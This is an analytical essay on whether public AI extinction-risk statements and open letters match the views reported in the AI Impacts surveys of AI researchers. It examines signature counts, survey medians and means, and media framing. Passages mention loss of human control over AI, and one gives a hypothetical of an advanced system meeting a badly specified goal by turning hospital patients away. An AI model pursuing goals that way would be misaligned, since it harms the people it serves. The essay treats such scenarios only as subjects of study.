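# AI extinction-risk statements and surveys of AI researchers: do they show the same expert opinion?

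## What the statements say and how they were signed

Since 2023, AI scientists, company heads and other public figures have signed open letters and short statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The best known is the extinction statement, a 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make present-day AI possible.

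About five months later, in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI venues a related question. The median answer was 5%, and individual answers ranged from near zero to very high.

Some readers of these two documents think that a field whose typical member sees a one-in-twenty chance of such an outcome has in effect endorsed the statement. Others think that most people in the field consider the outcome unlikely, and that the list of famous signatories gives a different impression. Still others think that a statement and a survey report different things, so they could hardly contradict each other. All of these readings depend on exactly what the signatories signed and how the organisers collected their names.

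### Signatures and survey answers

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is the average. A few very high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. For example, if five hypothetical respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19.2%. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 7.2% and the median would still be 5%.

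Dispersion is how widely the answers spread around the middle. Five people who answered 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6% would also have a median of 5%, but it would be odd to say they held the same opinion as the first five.

A survey team invites some or all of a defined group of people and gets a number from each person who replies, whatever their view of the subject. The organiser of a statement circulates a text for people to sign, and the count includes only supporters because nobody can sign "no". Outsiders can usually see how many people signed, but not how many read the text and declined or never opened the email, so they can't calculate what share of the people invited signed. However, a signature usually shows that a named person endorsed an exact wording, which an anonymous survey answer does not.

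The extinction statement is a priority claim, meaning a claim that a risk deserves attention or resources, with no probability attached. People disagree about whether signing such a claim commits the signer to some minimum probability.

### The two texts of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), two months before the extinction statement. Fortune (2023) reported that the non-profit's founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the former Skype executive Jaan Tallinn. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the press a week later. Its signatories call on all AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories can't arrange this quickly, the signatories want governments to impose a moratorium.

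The reasons given in the letter range from propaganda and automated jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not appear, though one question about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" comes close. Because a person could sign mainly out of worry about jobs or disinformation, it would be a mistake to count every signer as someone who fears extinction.

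According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard AI textbook) and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

Fortune counted over 1,100 names at launch, and the total on the institute's page is now 31,810. In its FAQs, the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories. Neither figure isolates AI researchers, since the professors could be from any field.

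Someone shared the letter on social media before the Future of Life Institute was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The institute replied that it had improved its process and that the names at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not give the same assurance for the other thirty thousand. In a general note on its open letters, the institute says that it uses an email check, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review every published name. It labels signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have declared their signature in public.

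The institute made only modest claims about agreement. It wrote in the FAQs that many leading AI scientists had signed, that some signatories did not agree "a hundred percent", and that it did not think full consensus on difficult issues was possible. It called the question of whether human-level AI is a realistic prospect polarising "even for scientists who work on AI every day".

The Center for AI Safety took a different approach and limited its *Statement on AI Risk* to a short preamble, one sentence and the names of the signatories. The sentence doesn't call for a pause or a regulator, give a date, or explain how extinction would come about, so people who disagree about all of those things can sign it. This is probably why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign alongside academics who wanted much tighter limits on those companies.

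The Center also screened its signatories more strictly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed each one by email or through personal contact. The organisers withheld each name until they had checked the address and judged the person's standing, because they thought a list of sufficiently prominent people would carry more authority. This screening makes the list better evidence about the individuals on it, but worse evidence about the field because the organisers chose for prominence.

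The Center's release gives no total number of signatories, but the Los Angeles Times (2023) described them as "hundreds of AI-involved business leaders and academics". The Center sorted them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". About three in five of the first 50 names are listed as scientists. The others include Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and the climate writer Bill McKibben.

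The labels are loose. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run Google DeepMind and Anthropic but did research first, count as scientists, while the chief technology officers of Microsoft and OpenAI are listed under the other heading. The proportion in the top 50 also may not hold further down the list.

Some prominent people did not sign. The Center itself pointed out that Meta's leaders had not, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted the absence of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Journalists often call LeCun, Hinton and Bengio the godfathers of AI. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, but only Hinton and Bengio signed the statement.

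The Center's page does not use the word "consensus". The stated aim is to make it easier to voice concern and to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge here means that each concerned person learns that the others are concerned, and that the others know it too. The phrase "growing number" would be accurate whether most AI researchers shared the concern or only one in twenty did.

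### The texts of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is shorter and much more radical. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it, "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Extinction appears only in the preamble, at the end of a list of concerns that starts with economic obsolescence. One page of the institute's site dates the text to 22 September, but Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the public launch to 22 October.

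The word "consensus" appears here as a condition for lifting the ban. The signatories assume that scientists do not yet agree that superintelligence would be safe, and they think this is reason enough to stop. They do not claim that scientists agree on the danger. The institute reused the 2023 wording almost exactly when it described the signatories as a "growing number of experts and public figures" who oppose a rush to superintelligence.

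The signature count rose quickly. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 names at launch, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute advertised more than 15,000. A later Center for AI Safety newsletter put the count above 50,000. The institute's own pages show both 71,390 and 134,015, probably because someone saved them at different times.

These counts cover the general public. The Future of Life Institute's press release quotes signatories such as Prince Harry, and other early signatories include Steve Bannon and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Hinton and Bengio also signed, but the total doesn't show how many of the 134,015 signatories have ever trained a model.

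Employees of the AI companies signed the next statement, "Pacing the Frontier", as a group, and may also have written it. It appeared on 28 July 2026, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints most of its wording. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results as AI systems take over more of the work. They add that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

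For *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the public list on the evening the letter was published. It had 1,134 entries, with 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. Nearly a quarter of the entries (267) were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check them. A day later, the title of Nolan (2026) gave a higher figure, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and soon afterwards Willison (2026) quoted 1,324 from the letter's site.

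The company chief scientists at the top of the list are plainly AI researchers. Signatories further down include a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive for the public sector. Many others list only an employer, or the title "Member of Technical Staff", which does not distinguish researchers from other engineers. The letter is good evidence of opinion inside a few companies, but it is hard to count the researchers who signed it.

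Unusually, this letter also came with comments from 70 of its signatories, which show how much people who signed the same text can disagree. In comments reported by The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, saw the main value in shared awareness and would rather the laboratories acted voluntarily before the government stepped in.

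By contrast, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that his only reason for signing was that he agreed with the statement. He added that the signatories he knew were sincere and were not seeking regulation that would favour their employers. Someone who read only the list of signatories could not tell his reasons from Sawyer's.

The most recent text, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), is a paper with 22 authors rather than signatories. They include Hinton, Bengio, the OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. They define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own progress, so that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. They argue that preliminary evidence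 suggests this is possible, and that governments should urgently gain insight into companies' automated research, develop ways to constrain it and prepare for the consequences.

Extinction comes up once in the argument. Loss of control over AI systems "could potentially lead to a range of catastrophic outcomes", with the marginalisation or extinction of humanity at the extreme end.

Putting one's name to a paper like this commits a person to much more than signing a sentence does, because authors answer for the whole argument, including its evidence and gaps. The gaps they acknowledge here include mixed data on whether computing power would limit progress and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would limit it. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz took part in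 a personal capacity, so their companies have not endorsed the paper.

About half of the 22 are career AI researchers. The rest are mostly philosophers, economists, lawyers and policy analysts. The summary of GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* uses the modest phrase "some experts think" for the forecast that AI could fully automate AI research within a few years.

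Several people appear on more than one of these texts. Five of the paper's authors (Hinton, Bengio, Horvitz, Dawn Song and Andrew Barto) are among the first 50 names on the extinction statement. Song also signed "Pacing the Frontier", as did Pachocki, Clark, Schulman and Dario Amodei. Adding up the signatures across the texts would therefore count some people three times. When the same people sign a new statement, it shows that they still hold their view, but it is weak evidence that the view has spread.

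### From "a growing number" to "experts"

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, was the first to describe it in stronger terms. Its statement page referred to a growing number of concerned people, but its press release of the same day described a "historic coalition" that was "establishing the risk of extinction" from future AI as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can express a view or draw attention to it, but they can't establish a risk as evidence would.

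The headline of the release went further and put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had endorsed a ranking of priorities, and a person can think that two dangers both deserve worldwide effort while thinking one far less likely than the other. But the Center did not use the word "consensus" in the release either.

Journalists then dropped the number altogether. The Los Angeles Times wrote that "experts have come together — again" to express worry. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent wrote for the Australian broadcaster ABC that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison", although Meta's leaders had kept quiet that day. The Daily Beast introduced its story on the superintelligence statement with the line "Experts warn that AI could trigger a human extinction", although the signatories included royals and television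 personalities as well as AI pioneers.

None of these lines is exactly false. "Experts warn" is true if several experts warn. But many readers will take it as a report on experts in general, as they would "doctors recommend", and nothing in the signature lists supports that reading.

Something similar happened to the request in "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan, writing in Fortune, reported that the employees wanted tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) left out that condition. It implied that Sawyer, who doubted that pacing would do more good than harm, was calling for a slowdown.

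None of the five texts gives a probability of extinction. The only percentage in the Center's 2023 release comes from an opinion poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of how much research effort improves AI, and calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if those estimates held after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. They give no such estimate for extinction, saying only that it "could" happen.

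## What AI authors answered when surveyed

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers for a probability, which the signatories did not give. According to its methods *FAQ*, the group has run ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition had the most respondents and is the best documented. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 2023 results as a preprint, a paper released before peer review. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025 and added results from 2022.

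### How AI Impacts ran the survey

AI Impacts invites people to its surveys based on what they have published. For the 2023 edition, it identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them and received 2,778 responses in October 2023, or 15% of the addresses that worked.

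The earlier editions covered only NeurIPS and ICML, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the authors at those conferences, because it was sharing the address list with another survey, and 738 people replied. The 2023 survey covered six venues, which could have changed the results even if nobody had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues checked this by separately analyzing the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found their opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

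The survey selects researchers regardless of fame, so a doctoral student with one accepted paper gets the same invitation as the head of a laboratory, and each answer counts once. Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories journalists name when they cover the extinction statement, was among the survey's 2,778 participants and let AI Impacts print his name.

The invitation emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid giving people with strong views on AI risk an extra reason to reply. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered risk, because the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier editions. The team offered $50 for a survey it estimated would take 16 minutes. In an earlier trial with a small group, people who expected the payment responded much more often than people who did not.

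The survey has some links to the people behind the statements. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder long interested in AI risk, paid for it. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues thank Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, two founders of the institute that published the pause letter, for help with the research. A sceptic might wonder whether the organisers chose questions that would produce alarming answers. However, the team publicly registered its analysis plan beforehand and released the anonymised data. Almost all of the 2023 questions were also identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the organisers could not have written most of them with the 2023 letters in mind.

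The questionnaire also covered when AI would be able to do dozens of specific tasks, how much society should prioritise safety research, whether public worry rests on misunderstanding, and how fast AI should progress. Answering all of it would have taken one person far too long, so the team gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. Randomising also let the team test wordings. If two random halves of the sample get different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than would be expected by chance, the wording must be the cause, because the halves are otherwise alike.

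### The four questions about extinction

Every respondent received what I will call the general question. Respondents had to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity (two good, one neutral and two bad), ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

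The last of these, the "extremely bad" outcome, includes extinction only as an example, so a respondent who feared a permanent worldwide dictatorship could reasonably have counted that too. Respondents also had to assume that HLMI would exist, so their answers are not forecasts of what will happen. Someone who gave this outcome 5% and thought there was an 80% chance of HLMI ever existing would be implying only a 4% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI.

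Each respondent then got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and none of them tells the respondent to assume HLMI. They differ as follows:

- In the AI-advances question, the cause is "future AI advances". About half of the respondents got this one.
- In the control question, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". About a quarter got it.
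- The 100-year question is the AI-advances question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. AI Impacts introduced it in 2023, and it went to the remaining quarter.

A future in which billions of people are alive but have permanently lost any say over what happens would count as a "yes" to all three, so none of the four questions gives a probability that everyone dies.

These are the 2023 results:

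| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI-advances question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control question | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year question | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 100-year limit made little difference, as one would expect if researchers think the dangerous period is fairly close. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, so a century covers most of the time in which they expected very advanced AI to appear. The higher numbers on the control question are odder, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways together.

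In the abstract, Grace and colleagues write that the respondents in the last column gave "at least" a 10% chance, but in the section on extinction they write "greater than" 10%. The peer-reviewed version also contains both phrases. The difference could matter a lot, because people like round numbers and many respondents probably typed exactly 10.

The 51% for the control question must include respondents who answered exactly 10%. The median answer to that question was 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% had answered more than 10%. So "at least 10%" is correct for that question, and presumably for the other three, since the team plotted all four shares in one chart under the label "10% or higher".

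### How the answers spread out

The published shares are enough to sort the answers to the general question into four bands. 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%. By subtraction:

- about 42% gave less than 5%
- about 20% gave 5% or more but less than 10%
- about 28% gave 10% or more but less than 25%
- about 10% gave 25% or more

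Grace and colleagues emphasise that a majority of respondents gave at least 5%, which they treat as a nontrivial probability. That majority depends on counting people who answered exactly 5%. The median was 5%, so no more than half of respondents gave a higher number, and it would be false to say that most of them put the risk above 5%. Of the respondents, 62% put it below 10%.

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones. On average, respondents gave a 52% chance to the two good outcomes together, 27% to the two bad ones and 21% to a neutral one. But 48% of those who thought good outcomes were likelier still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They were about a third of the whole sample (48% of 68%), and more than half of the 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

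Similarly, 59% of respondents who thought bad outcomes were likelier gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. I think this is easy to miss when people describe the survey as a contest between optimists and pessimists, since the typical respondent was mildly hopeful but would not rule out disaster.

For the direct questions, Grace and colleagues report the interquartile range, which is the gap between the lowest and highest answers in the middle half when all answers are ranked. On the AI-advances question it was 19 percentage points.

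The median answer was 5% and the interquartile range was 19 points. The lower quartile must therefore be between 0% and 5%, and the upper quartile between 19% and 24%, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or higher. The quartiles were most likely 1% and 20%, because people often enter those numbers. On the control question, the interquartile range was 29 points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 29% or higher.

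Few people who got the AI-advances question answered between 5% and 10%. The median was 5%, so at least half answered 5% or lower, and another 47% answered 10% or higher. That leaves at most 3% for answers in between, such as 7%. People seem to have chosen from a few round numbers.

### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

The means on the direct questions are about two to three times the medians. To see how this happens, consider ten invented respondents, whose answers I chose so that they would resemble the published results for the AI-advances question:

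0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 40%, 70%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The ten answers add up to 160, so the mean is 16%. The middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 20%, an interquartile range of 19 points, the same as in the real data. Slightly more of the real respondents gave 10% or more, at 47% compared with four of these ten.

The two most worried people account for 110 of the 160 points, and the lowest answers can't offset theirs because nobody can answer less than zero. When most answers are close to zero and the rest can be as high as 100%, the mean is nearly always higher than the median.

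If the two people in the middle of the ten had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled to 10%, while the mean would have risen by one point, to 17%. When hardly any answers fall between 5% and 10%, the median tends to be one or the other, and a small change in the answers can move it between them.

The median describes a typical respondent, so it is clearly the better number for reporting what most researchers think. The mean weights every estimate equally, so the minority who answered 40% or 70% raise it a lot. Someone using the survey to estimate the risk itself could defend the mean, but it would be misleading to say that "AI researchers think there is a 16% chance of extinction", since most of them gave a much lower number.

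### Differences between groups of respondents

There is little sign that the low median for the whole sample hides a group with very different views, such as senior researchers who dismiss the risk. On the direct questions, the median was 5% for both academics and people in industry. It was 10% for people who graduated in Asia and 5% for those who graduated in North America or Europe.

Grace and colleagues also checked whether seniority affected answers to the general question. The share of participants who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was 58% overall, 59% among those with over 1,000 citations and 56% among those with over 10,000. It was lower among people who had been in their current field for a long time: 54% after five years, 51% after ten and 48% after twenty. The team concluded that seniority had little effect. That seems fair for citations, but the twenty-year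 group was ten points below the full sample, a noticeable gap even if the group was small.

Grace and colleagues report inconsistent results on how respondents' answers varied with how much they had thought about the subject. In one table, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little or very little. In another table, the median answer to the same question among those who had thought more is 5%. Both results can't be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%.

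One of the tables must be wrong, and I suspect it is the one with the 71%. If the two percentages were right, about 1,000 people across that group of 1,113 and the 621 who had thought little would have given more than 10%. Only about 1,030 people in the entire sample gave 10% or more, so almost none of the several hundred who had thought about the subject a moderate amount could have done so, which is hard to believe.

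Both tables are in the preprint and the peer-reviewed version. Grace and colleagues rely on the doubtful one when they argue that their respondents were unlikely to have given much lower numbers if prompted differently. The direct questions showed a smaller gap, with a median of 9% for people who had thought more about AI risk and 5% for people who had thought less about it. Even there, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear whether thinking about AI risk makes people worried or whether worried people think about it more.

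### From 2016 to 2024

On the general question, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023.

The mean for extremely bad outcomes was less steady, falling from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so respondents seem to have moved towards the middle of the scale from both ends rather than simply become less worried.

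The direct questions don't show a clear fall either. The mean on the AI-advances question was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the mean on the control question went from 20.5% to 19.4%. The medians stayed at 5% and 10%. Only 149 and 162 people answered these questions in 2022, and their answers varied widely, so each 2022 mean could easily be off by two points or more in either direction. An error of that size could hide a small real change.

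The 2022 survey closed in early August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey came after both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Between the two, respondents' forecast for HLMI moved forward by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. None of the risk estimates rose by more than half a point, though one would expect larger increases if the publicity around the letters had frightened the field, or if respondents thought faster progress made disaster much likelier. This compares only two samples a year apart, and it can't rule out that several influences cancelled out.

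A different team ran a similar survey in 2019, between the first two editions of ESPAI. It invited people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018, and 524 took part. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts found 5% both before and after, but the 2019 team had reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so I would not treat the lower figure as a temporary drop in researchers' estimates.

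AI Impacts ran the fourth edition of its survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article mainly about interviews with AI laboratory employees, briefly covers the results. It reports a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18% for a question about extinction or permanent, severe weakening of humanity, with 1,489 answers. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied.

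These figures are second-hand, and Smartmania does not give the exact wording of the question. If they are for the control question, the median of 10% had not changed since 2022 and the mean had fallen slightly from 19.4%. If they are for the AI-advances question, the median had doubled in a year and the mean had risen from 16.2%.

The AI-advances question is the more likely of the two, though I am not certain. The Czech description does not mention control, and only a quarter of respondents got the control question in 2023, so 1,489 answers would be surprisingly many for it. Anyone who quotes "a median of 10%" from ESPAI should say which question and year they mean.

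Even if the median on the AI-advances question did double, opinion may have moved only a little. In 2023, 47% of respondents to that question already answered 10% or more, and almost nobody answered between 5% and 10%. Another three or four people in every hundred answering 10% would have been enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by less than two percentage points.

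## The view that the surveys bear the statements out

Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts and has led all four editions of ESPAI. She and her co-authors make the best-known case that the signatories speak for much of their field. They note that prominent AI researchers have described AI as an existential risk, meaning one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future, and cite the extinction statement as an example. They write that their own results suggest this concern is "widely held within the AI research community". If they are right, a much larger group of researchers shares the signatories' concern but did not sign the statement.

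### The case for a shared concern

In the FAQ published by AI Impacts, Grace writes that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. For example, MIT Technology Review ran a 2016 article titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, which Grace and colleagues list among earlier expert surveys. Grace argues that if the field had no such worries, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured.

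The claim that nobody in the field sees a danger is easy to disprove, even with inaccurate forecasts. Suppose half the engineers who designed a dam thought there was at least a 5% chance of it bursting. They might all be poor judges of probability, but it would still be false to say that they saw no danger. Grace similarly argues that the answers to her survey are rough guesses, but that they show it was a mistake to assume researchers were confident of safety. She thinks this justifies a serious investigation.

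Grace also thinks that public argument gives a poor idea of what the field believes. She told Pillay (2024), for the TIME profile *Katja Grace*, that the "loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" would give quite a different picture from the survey. Her point applies to alarmed researchers as much as to dismissive ones, so it is also a reason not to infer the field's opinion from a list of signatories.

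Researchers inside the AI companies now state their estimates of extinction risk openly. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned, writing that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

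But Hubinger works on AI safety, so his estimate is weak evidence of what a typical researcher thinks, and Coxon did not say how many of the people building AI he meant. ESPAI is better evidence on this point because it covers thousands of authors, most of whom do not work on safety. More than half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more.

The result also holds from 2016 to 2023 and on every version of the question. Two of the three direct questions cover only part of what the third covers, and someone who gives the narrower outcome a 5% chance should give the broader one at least that much. AI Impacts therefore pools the three groups' answers and infers that the median researcher puts the overall chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5% or more.

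The control question showed that people don't always answer so consistently, but little depends on this step because each group's median was already at least 5%.

The fourth edition seems to fit the pattern. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the blogger Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of answers were 1% or lower, the median was 10% and a quarter were 25% or higher. He does not name the survey, but the date and the median match ESPAI's.

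Nearly half of the net optimists surveyed in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the concern is not limited to pessimists.

I think the timing is the strongest part of the case. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. If so, an anonymous survey should have picked up the concern before anyone organised a public letter. Respondents in 2022, before both letters, were indeed about as worried as those in 2023, so the letters can't have created the concern.

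### What respondents wanted to prioritise

The statement's signatories asked for reducing the risk to be a priority and gave no probability, so an estimate of 5% does not by itself show agreement with them. Two sets of ESPAI questions come closer to what they asked for.

In three surveys, AI Impacts asked researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. It defined this as research that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. The share answering "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The 19-point rise from 2016 to 2022 is too large to be chance, even though the samples were small (167 and 263 people). The two-point rise from 2022 to 2023, when the sample was 1,329, could easily be chance.

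So nearly all of the increase came before the pause letter and the extinction statement. The increase may also understate the change in opinion, because respondents compared the amount of safety research they wanted with the amount being done at the time. That amount was almost certainly higher in 2023 than in 2016, so respondents who wanted "more" in 2023 were asking for an increase from a higher level.

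Seventy percent of respondents wanted safety research to be prioritised more. Grace and colleagues describe this as "broad agreement", which seems fair. Pillay went further in TIME and wrote that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, although three in ten respondents did not ask for more of it.

The question covers much more than extinction. The examples that respondents saw were:

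- making machine learning easier for humans to interpret, for the sake of safety
- research on long-term existential risks
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

Only one of these four examples is about the danger named in the extinction statement. In 2023, half of the respondents also saw a fifth example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models, and adding it made no detectable difference to their answers. Someone who worries about unfair hiring software and thinks the idea of extinction from AI is absurd could sensibly answer "much more".

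If 70% of respondents wanted more safety research and only 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, then at least 12% wanted more safety research but put that chance below 5%.

The other set of questions is about an argument by Stuart Russell, who also advised on the pause letter. He argues that with a highly advanced AI system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a hospital might tell such a system to cut waiting times, and the system might do so by turning patients away. The more capable the system, the more damage a badly specified goal could do. Researchers usually call this the alignment problem.

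AI Impacts summarised the argument and asked respondents whether it pointed to an important problem. In 2023, 54% said it did, with 41% calling the problem very important and 13% calling it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, with 36% answering "harder" and 21% "much harder". Respondents in 2023 rated the problem as more important and more difficult than respondents did in 2016.

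This supports the signatories more directly than the question about safety research does, because many accounts of how AI could escape human control involve goals that don't match what people want. But a respondent could also rate the problem highly because today's systems misread instructions, an everyday nuisance for engineers that need not lead to catastrophe.

### Important, but not more valuable to work on today

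AI Impacts also asked how valuable it is to work on Russell's problem today, compared with other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable, and the result was the same in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this in both the text and the caption to their chart.

A majority of respondents rated the problem at least very important, but the typical respondent would not have moved researchers to it from other work. This makes it harder to claim that the field shares the signatories' sense of urgency.

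However, these answers don't contradict the extinction statement. The signatories compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while the respondents compared one research problem with others in their own field. A researcher might also think the problem is important but too hard to make progress on yet. The respondents on the whole expected human-level AI around 2047, so some could have thought in 2023 that there was time to wait. I expect some of them would answer differently now, but I don't know of any newer figures for this question.

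The answers to another survey question limit what the signatories can claim. AI Impacts asked 671 people how far concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and 17% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind. That is plausible, since a researcher can think the public fears the wrong things and still see a real danger. If the 671 were typical of the sample, at least 13% of respondents must have held both views, because the shares holding each, 55% and 58%, add up to 113%.

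AI Impacts also asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, including 5% who chose "much slower", while 27% chose the current rate and 39% a faster one. Even if a six-month pause counts as "somewhat slower" progress over five years, no more than about a third of respondents leaned towards the pause letter's request.

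According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. With so few respondents, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, so although opinion may have shifted a little since 2023, this poll can't show it. In any case, a researcher can share the concern behind the pause letter but still reject a pause.

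### "Widely held" and "consensus"

A view can be "widely held" in a field even if a large minority rejects it, and 42% of the 2023 respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Grace and colleagues don't claim a consensus on extinction. In summing up their results, they say that some of the biggest areas of consensus were on how wide the range of possible futures looks.

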